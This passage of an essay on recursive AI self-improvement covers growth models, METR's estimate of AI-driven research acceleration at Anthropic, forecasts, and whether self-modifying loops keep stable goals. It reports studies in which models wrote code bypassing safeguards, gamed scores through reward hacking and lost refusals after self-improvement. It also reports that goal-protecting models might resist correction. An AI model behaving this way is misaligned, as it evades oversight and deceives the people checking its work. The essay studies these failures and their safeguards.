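In the accelerating case, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 years, by the same sum as before with years in place of points. Probably nobody in the field expects this literally. One reason it couldn't happen, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is that every trip around the loop takes some time. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, progress could still become extremely fast, but it could not become infinite by a certain date.

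In the model, AI also gets cheaper to run but not more intelligent. Real systems can improve in both ways, so the essay describes this kind of model as closer to a lower bound.

### Estimates of λ/β

It is hard to measure λ and β separately, but the ratio is easier. When A grows at a steady percentage rate, the effect of harder ideas must exactly cancel the effect of more research effort. In symbols, β × g_A = λ × g_R, where g_A and g_R are the growth rates of A and R. It follows that:

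λ/β = g_A / g_R

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this formula to other researchers' estimates. Software progress has cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, so A has roughly tripled annually. Research staff and computing power have also grown about threefold a year. The ratio is therefore about 1, which is the border between speeding up and slowing down.

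Other estimates of software progress would raise or lower the ratio considerably. If research effort still triples each year, the ratio is 2.1 with software progress of 10 times a year, and 0.4 with 1.5 times a year, the rate one group found for small models. The formula also assumes steady growth, but growth may no longer be steady. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

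Older industries give less reason to expect acceleration. From farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

### Experiments need compute

The simple model also assumes that research requires only labour. But researchers need computing power to test ideas by training models, and better software does not produce more chips. According to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

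How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Suppose research effort is R = √(L × E), where L is labour and E is compute for experiments. If AI makes labour 100 times as plentiful and compute stays fixed, R rises only tenfold. R then grows only half as fast as the software, so acceleration requires λ/β to exceed 2, well above the central estimate of 1. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, extra labour alone adds nothing. But better judgment could make each experiment more informative, and better algorithms reduce the compute that some experiments need. In 2025 Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive.

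Compute may also limit how useful a discovery is. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that improvements in algorithms had helped large models more than small ones, by about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability is:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, not research compute, and T is training compute. Once A is greater than T, better algorithms don't increase capability until someone builds more computers. This is a problem for the 2023 plan, because its tests on tiny models would tend to reject an idea that helps mainly at large scale.

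Some parts of the work will also reach their limits before others. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast. If a training process has two steps that use the same amount of compute, eliminating one step's compute only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to check and then has to wait for the rest. They suggest that elicitation is one of the areas likely to improve a lot, because checking the result takes few resources.

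Data could be another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that generated data works fairly well for mathematics and coding, where checking is easy, but that AI will probably need a new approach to learn other subjects from few examples. Researchers disagree about how serious this limit is. Beren Millidge argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, while Ho and colleagues argue that most of it makes better use of existing data.

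Money can relieve some of these shortages. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. But chips and power stations take longer to build than software, so this loop is slower.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this with published figures. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. On their figures, each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a ratio λ/β of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, or roughly 15% more effort per point.

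They then estimated the real figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

Dividing 9% by the 15% threshold gives a k of about 0.6 for the series. The true figure may well be lower, since Cunningham and colleagues think that staff overestimate their gains and that research also depends on inputs other than labour. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be growing. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but could become so in the near future. By the same calculation, staff would have had to become about 12 times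 as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. The loop is too weak to sustain itself on both estimates, and the gap between them is a fair measure of how uncertain the inputs are.

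Naam also argued, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of research, that improvements were getting more expensive, and that there was no sign of progress speeding up. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running many copies of a model solves problems faster but adds little on the hardest ones, which would mean a low λ for AI labour. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from research spending, finding that each unit of progress had cost more than the last.

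The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. Models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics because both reward persistence and have many easy discoveries left. But the compute argument applies to training large models, and checking a proof doesn't require that.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

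Soon after Naam claimed that nothing was speeding up, METR published a serious challenge to that claim in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

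The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes METR's list of what they could examine, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

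The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

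The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, whose training ended between July and October.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

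METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", and that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. On the simplest reading, Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so without AI it would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate.

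This is the weakest part of the public argument. The benchmark scores show that progress became faster but not why, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed some and whether the conclusions depended on it. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment more for the 80% than for the 1.9.

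METR heard that AI mainly assisted researchers and seldom made important contributions by itself, though there were signs that this would soon change. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, since staff gave them with little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

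Twelve is also roughly the figure that Cunningham and colleagues' loop would need to sustain itself over 16 points. That doesn't show that Anthropic has reached the threshold, because the internal model is presumably more than 16 points better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a poll about people's own work doesn't measure research effort. But the fourfold figure used for the 9% estimate also came from staff, and it was out of date by October.

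METR also cautions that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on less clear-cut work. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more kinds of research.

METR also looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data, and saw no evidence that any of these would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the compute argument, and it comes from people who had seen the internal figures. But METR changed its mind about the limits several times as it learned more, and says it is not confident in its current view.

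### Anthropic's account

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

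The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic report in May, partly because its staff survey had too few people and imprecise questions.

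ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, made the day METR's assessment came out. He agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

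Anthropic was about to go public, so it had a financial reason to appear to be moving fast. It also had a reason to seem cautious, because its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down. METR's findings are more credible than Anthropic's because METR had no stake in the share sale, but METR depended on Anthropic for all of its data.

### From a doubling to a runaway

Some readers thought the doubling implied much more than it seemed to. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of 2. Her argument has three steps:

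1. Capability depends on software and training compute. Since compute did not grow faster than before, software had to supply all the extra growth. If the two had contributed equally in the past, software now has to progress three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Software progress depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If they matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
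3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, staying at the new speed takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as people could supply alone.

Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported. She compares the 10 to giving every researcher ten days of work time per calendar day. If the uplift keeps compounding, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

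The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks. METR puts little weight on the polls, and the 10 depends on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If experiments matter more, a doubling would require a much larger uplift, which might suggest instead that AI caused less of the acceleration or that the index exaggerates it.

In Cotra's own model, if software and compute contribute equally, doubling the old rate of progress takes 9 times the labour. Quadrupling it requires software progress at 7 times the old speed, and therefore 49 times the labour. These figures don't account for new ideas becoming harder to find. For the extrapolation to hold, AI's contribution must therefore grow very quickly, not just stay large.

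METR's result doesn't settle whether the gains will compound. In the growth model, a loop with a k of 0.5 eventually doubles the growth that outside inputs would produce alone, but it still fades if those inputs stop growing. Anthropic's staff and compute were growing throughout. A loop well below the threshold could therefore produce a doubling, although one that has just crossed it might look the same at first. Over the following years, progress would keep speeding up above the threshold even if staff and compute grew no faster than before, while below it the rate of progress would level off.

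### Forecasts of automated research

Many forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's report. Mowshowitz moved his only slightly because he thought Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying much the same. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI timelines, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he also warns that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

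| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by METR | August 2025 | 20% chance that growth in effective compute (software and training compute combined) triples by 2029 |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | August 2025 | 8% chance of the same |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that could build its successor by itself |
| OpenAI | 2026 | Target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
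| Benjamin Todd | November 2026 | Claude plausibly does nearly all of Anthropic's AI research by the end of 2027, if the trend continues |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% chance in 2027 of superintelligence that can fully automate AI research |

The 8% from superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, now looks low, given that METR would not be surprised by a tripling at one company by October 2026. However, the survey asked about a slightly different measure. The other forecasts are harder to judge because Clark and OpenAI have a direct interest in the subject, and Todd's relies on extending a short trend in Anthropic's own ratings of how much work Claude leads.

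### What this means for a fixed model

METR's assessment is good evidence for the broad path but weak evidence for the narrow one. METR's index compares a series of models that Anthropic newly trained, so the weights θ changed from one model to the next. People directed most of the research, and training the models took huge amounts of compute. A fixed model improving its prompts has none of these sources of progress.

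In the growth model, a laboratory's better software leads to a more capable language model, which then helps improve the software. If the weights never change, the loop can improve only how well the model uses its abilities and what information it receives. Those gains can be large, but they are the kind that Cunningham and colleagues expect to come in spurts. For example, AIDE²'s savings from shorter prompts are limited because a prompt can only get so short. Self-training loops have also tended to level off, even though they change the weights.

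The assistants that sped up Anthropic's research worked inside scaffolds, and better prompts and tools may account for part of their usefulness. A company could find out how much by using the same model for several months while its agents continued to revise their own prompts and tools. If research kept speeding up with the same weights, that would be evidence for the narrow path.

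## Would a self-improving loop keep a stable goal?

A self-improving loop has stable performance if its results don't get worse over the rounds, and a stable goal if each version aims at the same thing as the version before. If a company let its agents revise their own prompts and tools for months, the agents might end up working badly, or they might work well at something the company didn't want.

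A self-improving loop can have stable performance without a stable goal, and vice versa. An agent that gradually loses the ability to use its tools has unstable performance, though it may still be attempting the same tasks. An agent that gets better at programming every week but also becomes more willing to write malicious software has stable performance and an unstable goal.

Decay is easier to notice because it lowers the loop's own score. Examples include context collapse, model collapse, and STOP's results with weaker models. Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP 25 times with GPT-3.5, and only 12% of the runs improved the score by at least 3%. Some rewrites did little harm to a short puzzle program but damaged the longer improver. When most candidates were harmful, the loop could select an improver that returned its input unchanged, which stopped progress.

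### Where the goal sits

In most scaffold loops, the evaluator defines the goal, and people wrote the evaluator, which the loop can't edit. AIDE², for example, judged agents by the same hidden grade at the last step as at the first. Such a goal can't drift, but it covers only what the evaluator measures. An unmeasured property, such as refusing harmful requests, can change at random, and it will tend to disappear if it lowers the agent's score.

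The goal can also be written in text that the loop rewrites. Zelikman and colleagues at first wrote STOP's resource limits, such as the number of calls to the language model, into the improver itself. Later versions of the improver often left them out for "simplification". Most programs stayed within the limits at first even without strict enforcement, but those that didn't scored higher, so the loop favoured them. The researchers moved the limits into the description of the scoring function.

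Repeated rewriting can remove an instruction even if nothing selects against it. If an instruction survives each rewrite with probability q, and never comes back once lost, it survives n rewrites with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.95, its chance of surviving 20 rewrites is about 36%.

Finally, a goal can be a tendency that training produced in the model's weights. Loops that revise only prompts or scaffolds don't change that tendency, though new text may override it. A loop that trains the weights can change it with any update, and the change is harder to spot than a sentence missing from a prompt.

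On the broad path, the old model's aims don't carry over automatically when a laboratory trains a new one, so staff have to instil them again through the training signal. If AI systems write more of that signal, the next model's aims will depend more on those systems' aims.

### Selection can look like purpose

A loop can look strongly goal-directed even if the part that proposes changes has no goal, because the direction can come entirely from the evaluator. Suppose a program makes one random edit to an agent each round, and each edit is equally likely to raise or lower the agent's score by one point. If the loop keeps only the edits that raise the score, the score climbs by about 50 points in 100 rounds.

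AIDE²'s best grade could not fall, because the loop discarded every rewrite that didn't score higher than the best so far. The rising line in its results is therefore not evidence that the research agent was trying to improve itself.

Researchers could test whether the system itself has a goal by removing or changing the score. For example, they could take an agent from a loop that rewarded fast code, let it edit itself for 20 rounds with no score, and then run another 20 rounds with a score that rewards short code. If the edits stop favoring speed when there is no score, then start favoring short code under the new one, the goal was in the evaluator. If the agent keeps making its code faster in both cases, even when this lowers its score, the goal is in the system. Researchers could then delete the relevant instructions and memories to see whether the goal is stored in that text or in the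 model's weights.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a goal that survives self-modification. Its initial software contains axioms, statements that it takes as true, which describe its hardware, its own code and what it knows about its surroundings. The axioms also include its goal, in the form of a utility function u that measures success. As Schmidhuber explains in *Gödel Machines*, part of the software searches for the proof that each rewrite requires. Slightly simplified, the machine has to prove this:

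E[u | rewrite now] > E[u | keep searching]

E is the expected value. The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so a rewrite that brings a small gain but blocks a larger one doesn't qualify. For this reason, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) describes each qualifying rewrite as globally optimal, with no risk of getting stuck at a local maximum.

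The same condition protects the goal. Suppose a rewrite would replace u with a function that is easier to maximise. The machine evaluates the rewrite using its current u. A successor that pursued something else would normally score lower on u, so the machine would find no proof that the rewrite is an improvement and would keep u.

However, the machine can rewrite any part of its code. According to Schmidhuber's anniversary essay on AI, *2006* (2007), it may even destroy its proof searcher if that is optimal according to the utility function. The standard for judging the first rewrite stays fixed, and the proof for that rewrite has to cover everything the successor will do.

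The guarantee also depends on the axioms. If u leaves out something that people care about, the machine will preserve the omission as reliably as the rest of u, so a stable goal is desirable only if the original goal was right.

The larger obstacle is finding proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most changes to an AI system can't in practice be proven to help. For instance, a tool for running tests may help an agent in one setting and hinder it in another. *Simple Algorithmic Principles* adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. But people and language models often find useful changes without being able to prove that they help, and current systems rely on such changes.

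Passing a test doesn't show what a new version will do in situations the test leaves out. Tests can therefore support a claim that performance is stable, but they provide much less evidence about the goal unless they measure it directly.

### A judge that shares the author's history

A goal can drift even if its wording never changes. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model edit 23 college application essays over five rounds. Another copy of the same model graded each version from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Human graders then scored the essays without knowing the earlier versions or the model's comments. Both copies of the model and the human graders had the same written criteria.

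With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. The divergence is an example of in-context reward hacking, in which a score rises within a conversation without a matching rise in quality or any change to the model's weights. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

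A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, with no history, gave scores close to the human ones, so poor judging alone does not explain the gap. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier versions. When both saw the same history, a longer one widened the gap. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both copies to exploit the same misreadings of the criteria.

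With only 23 essays in each setting, a gap that is not statistically significant could still be real, and both models are now old. But the experiment shows a weakness in any loop where one model fills both roles. Using a judge that hasn't read the conversation is an easy precaution.

### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for "misevolution", their term for harmful side effects in agents that improve themselves. They tested agents before and after changes to the weights, the memory or the workflow (the order of steps and calls to the model). They also tried simple remedies, mostly added instructions, though for the weights they used a short round of safety training.

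| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out such requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory | Acted against the interests of users or others | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refused harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out such requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
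| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B) | Safe answers | – | 59.5% | 62.75% |

In the first memory experiment, a coding agent wrote strategies based on three rounds of ordinary bug-fixing. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused far fewer harmful requests than an agent with no memory. That agent also had less coding text in its prompt, so part of the difference may come from the extra text rather than from what the strategies contained.

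The third row comes from 40 invented cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the model a record of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. Models often repeated whatever had earned high ratings, even when it was wrong for the new case. One medical agent gave only reassurance and breathing advice to a person who had been shot. The models made no such errors without the record, so the wrong goal came from the record rather than the weights.

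The workflow result may need no change of aim at all. The optimised workflow made three attempts at each task, and a final step chose among them, often preferring the most detailed. Suppose that each attempt refuses independently with probability 0.363, and that the final step always prefers an answer to a refusal. The whole system then refuses only if all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The model could have stayed exactly as cautious as before while the system around it became much less cautious.

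Safety losses are harder to dismiss when self-training changes a model's weights. Shao and colleagues trained two models with the Absolute Zero method for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps. The share of safe answers declined gradually, even when the model's own training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In another experiment, an agent that operates a computer no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites after training itself.

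Drift can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved safely until about round 60 of 100, then got much worse. According to its records, it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The test used only ten questions at a time, so the timing is approximate, but a single rewarded mistake can evidently redirect an agent that learns from its own history.

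Shao and colleagues also found that agents often created or accepted insecure tools. These results show carelessness more than drift, because there was no earlier, safer version of the agent to compare with.

### Reward hacking in STOP, DGM and AIDE²

STOP provided early evidence of how often a model removes its own restrictions. GPT-4 wrote code that bypassed a safeguard in 0.42% of 10,000 attempts to improve the first improver, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5. A written warning did not reduce these rates, which rose to 0.46% and 0.17%, though neither increase was statistically significant.

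Even rare edits that bypass the safeguard matter in a long loop. At 0.42% per edit, the chance of at least one across 99 edits, the number of rewrites in AIDE²'s main run, is about 34%. If such an edit also raises the score, selection can preserve it.

Zelikman and colleagues found nothing explicitly malicious in the model's plans, which included reasons such as efficiency. They also call a model's "intent" ill-defined. In another case, a scoring flaw gave a program an accuracy of over 1,000%. That number was obviously wrong, but a false score of 95% might have gone unnoticed.

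Zhang and colleagues used DGM to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used, but one agent raised its score without solving the underlying problem. The researchers found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the ordinary coding runs.

In AIDE², reward hacking became less common. Srikanth and colleagues tested agents on kernel-writing tasks not used in the run and counted how often a kernel's measured speed-up failed to carry over to a full training program. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% after step 47 and 32% for the final agent. Weco's human-built agent had a rate of 39%.

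These percentages come from 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so they correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, but they may not be, since one kernel can appear in several training programs. The difference between the final agent and the human-built one could easily be due to chance. Still, the loop selected agents only for their grades, so the result is some evidence that such selection doesn't always make reward hacking worse.

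Srikanth and colleagues also note that AIDE² repaired a faulty scoring script instead of exploiting it. This is weak evidence of an honest aim, because the fault made solutions fail, so repairing it could also raise the score.

### How well do the safeguards work?

Hiding the tests from the agent is the best-supported safeguard for scaffold loops. Zhang and colleagues found that DGM agents gamed the score more often when they could see the functions that checked it, though they give no figures. AIDE²'s private scores may also have helped to reduce reward hacking, but the size of the effect is unknown because there was no matching run with visible scores. The final agent also had a standing instruction to prefer robust solutions because the final scoring would use data it couldn't see, and this instruction may explain some of the reduction.

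The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, concludes that hidden tests and private scores work better than warnings in a prompt. STOP's failed warning supports this, but other instructions have worked better. When Shao and colleagues told agents to check outside code for danger before using it, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose from 7.28% to 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2.70% to 68.5%. A warning may work better when the model has overlooked a danger than when ignoring the warning improves its score. In the experiments on memory and workflow, instructions recovered only about a quarter of the lost safety.

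Keeping old versions makes it possible to undo a bad change. The idea goes back at least to the 1990s, when Schmidhuber and colleagues developed the success-story algorithm. Ren and colleagues describe it as undoing earlier self-modifications to keep only those that help it gain reward faster over the long term. DGM's archive also lets people trace every change and return to an earlier agent. A version of DGM without the archive made less progress, because a poor edit made later improvements harder.

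That comparison measured performance, though, and the archive's effect on goals is unknown. A rollback also needs a trigger, and a fall in ratings would not have worked for the customer-service agent, because its ratings rose as it went wrong.

A loop can test safety directly and reject any version that refuses fewer harmful requests. It should compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor. If the refusal rate may fall by one percentage point each round, it could fall 20 points in 20 rounds without triggering a rejection. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety to the evaluation criteria, and perhaps giving the system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and stop the rest.

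Human approval is among the hardest safeguards to evaluate. Zhang and colleagues monitored DGM's code changes and ran its agents in isolation with time limits, but didn't measure how much the monitoring helped. AIDE² produced about 12 rewrites a day, few enough for a person to read. Reading them may not be enough, since Srikanth and colleagues say their final agents are complex and hard to interpret, with parts that may do nothing. If a process tested a million ideas, as in the 2023 plan, people could check only a small sample.

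### Do better models guard their aims?

The problem may shrink as models improve. A better model can understand what its instructions are for, notice when a rewrite leaves one out, and recognise that a high score doesn't always mean good work. If it also acts to achieve its present goal, it has the same reason as a Gödel machine to avoid creating a successor with a different one.

Some results fit this argument. GPT-4 showed less in-context reward hacking than GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 had the lowest rate of harmful choices among the seven models that Shao and colleagues tested with records of past ratings. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a strong model, had the highest rate, and GPT-4 bypassed STOP's safeguard more than three times as often as GPT-3.5. A more capable model may be better both at following the purpose of a rule and at finding ways around the rule.

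Protecting a goal is useful only if the goal is good. If training gave a model a slightly wrong goal, a model that protects its goals would preserve the mistake and might resist correction. The people running the loop therefore need the goal to survive the system's own edits but still change when they decide to change it, and these two requirements can conflict.

### What is the "self"?

All this assumes that there is one thing whose goal could stay the same. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He points out that something has to generate the improvement signal and something has to change it. In his view, today's models can't generate signals of the same quality across all the layers of their own design.

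He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so that the sound repeats until it becomes noise. Agents that are copies of one model bring little variety, and he thinks real improvement needs varied input from outside. As evidence, he cites the experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues had agents attempt unpublished research questions.

The comparison fits Pan and colleagues' essays well, because the same model wrote and judged them, reading the same history in both roles. It fits the research agents less well. Their main failures were settling on a method too early and spending their budgets badly, and a different source of ideas might not have fixed either. The comparison doesn't apply to a loop that gets new information from a compiler or a training run, even if every agent in it is a copy of the same model.

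Salvaggio's question is harder to answer because it depends on what counts as the "self". In AIDE², a separate agent, running on a different company's model, wrote all the changes to the research agent. If the "self" is the research agent, it didn't improve itself. If the "self" is the whole system, it includes the people who chose the tasks and the scoring rule, and the goal stayed the same because those people didn't change it.
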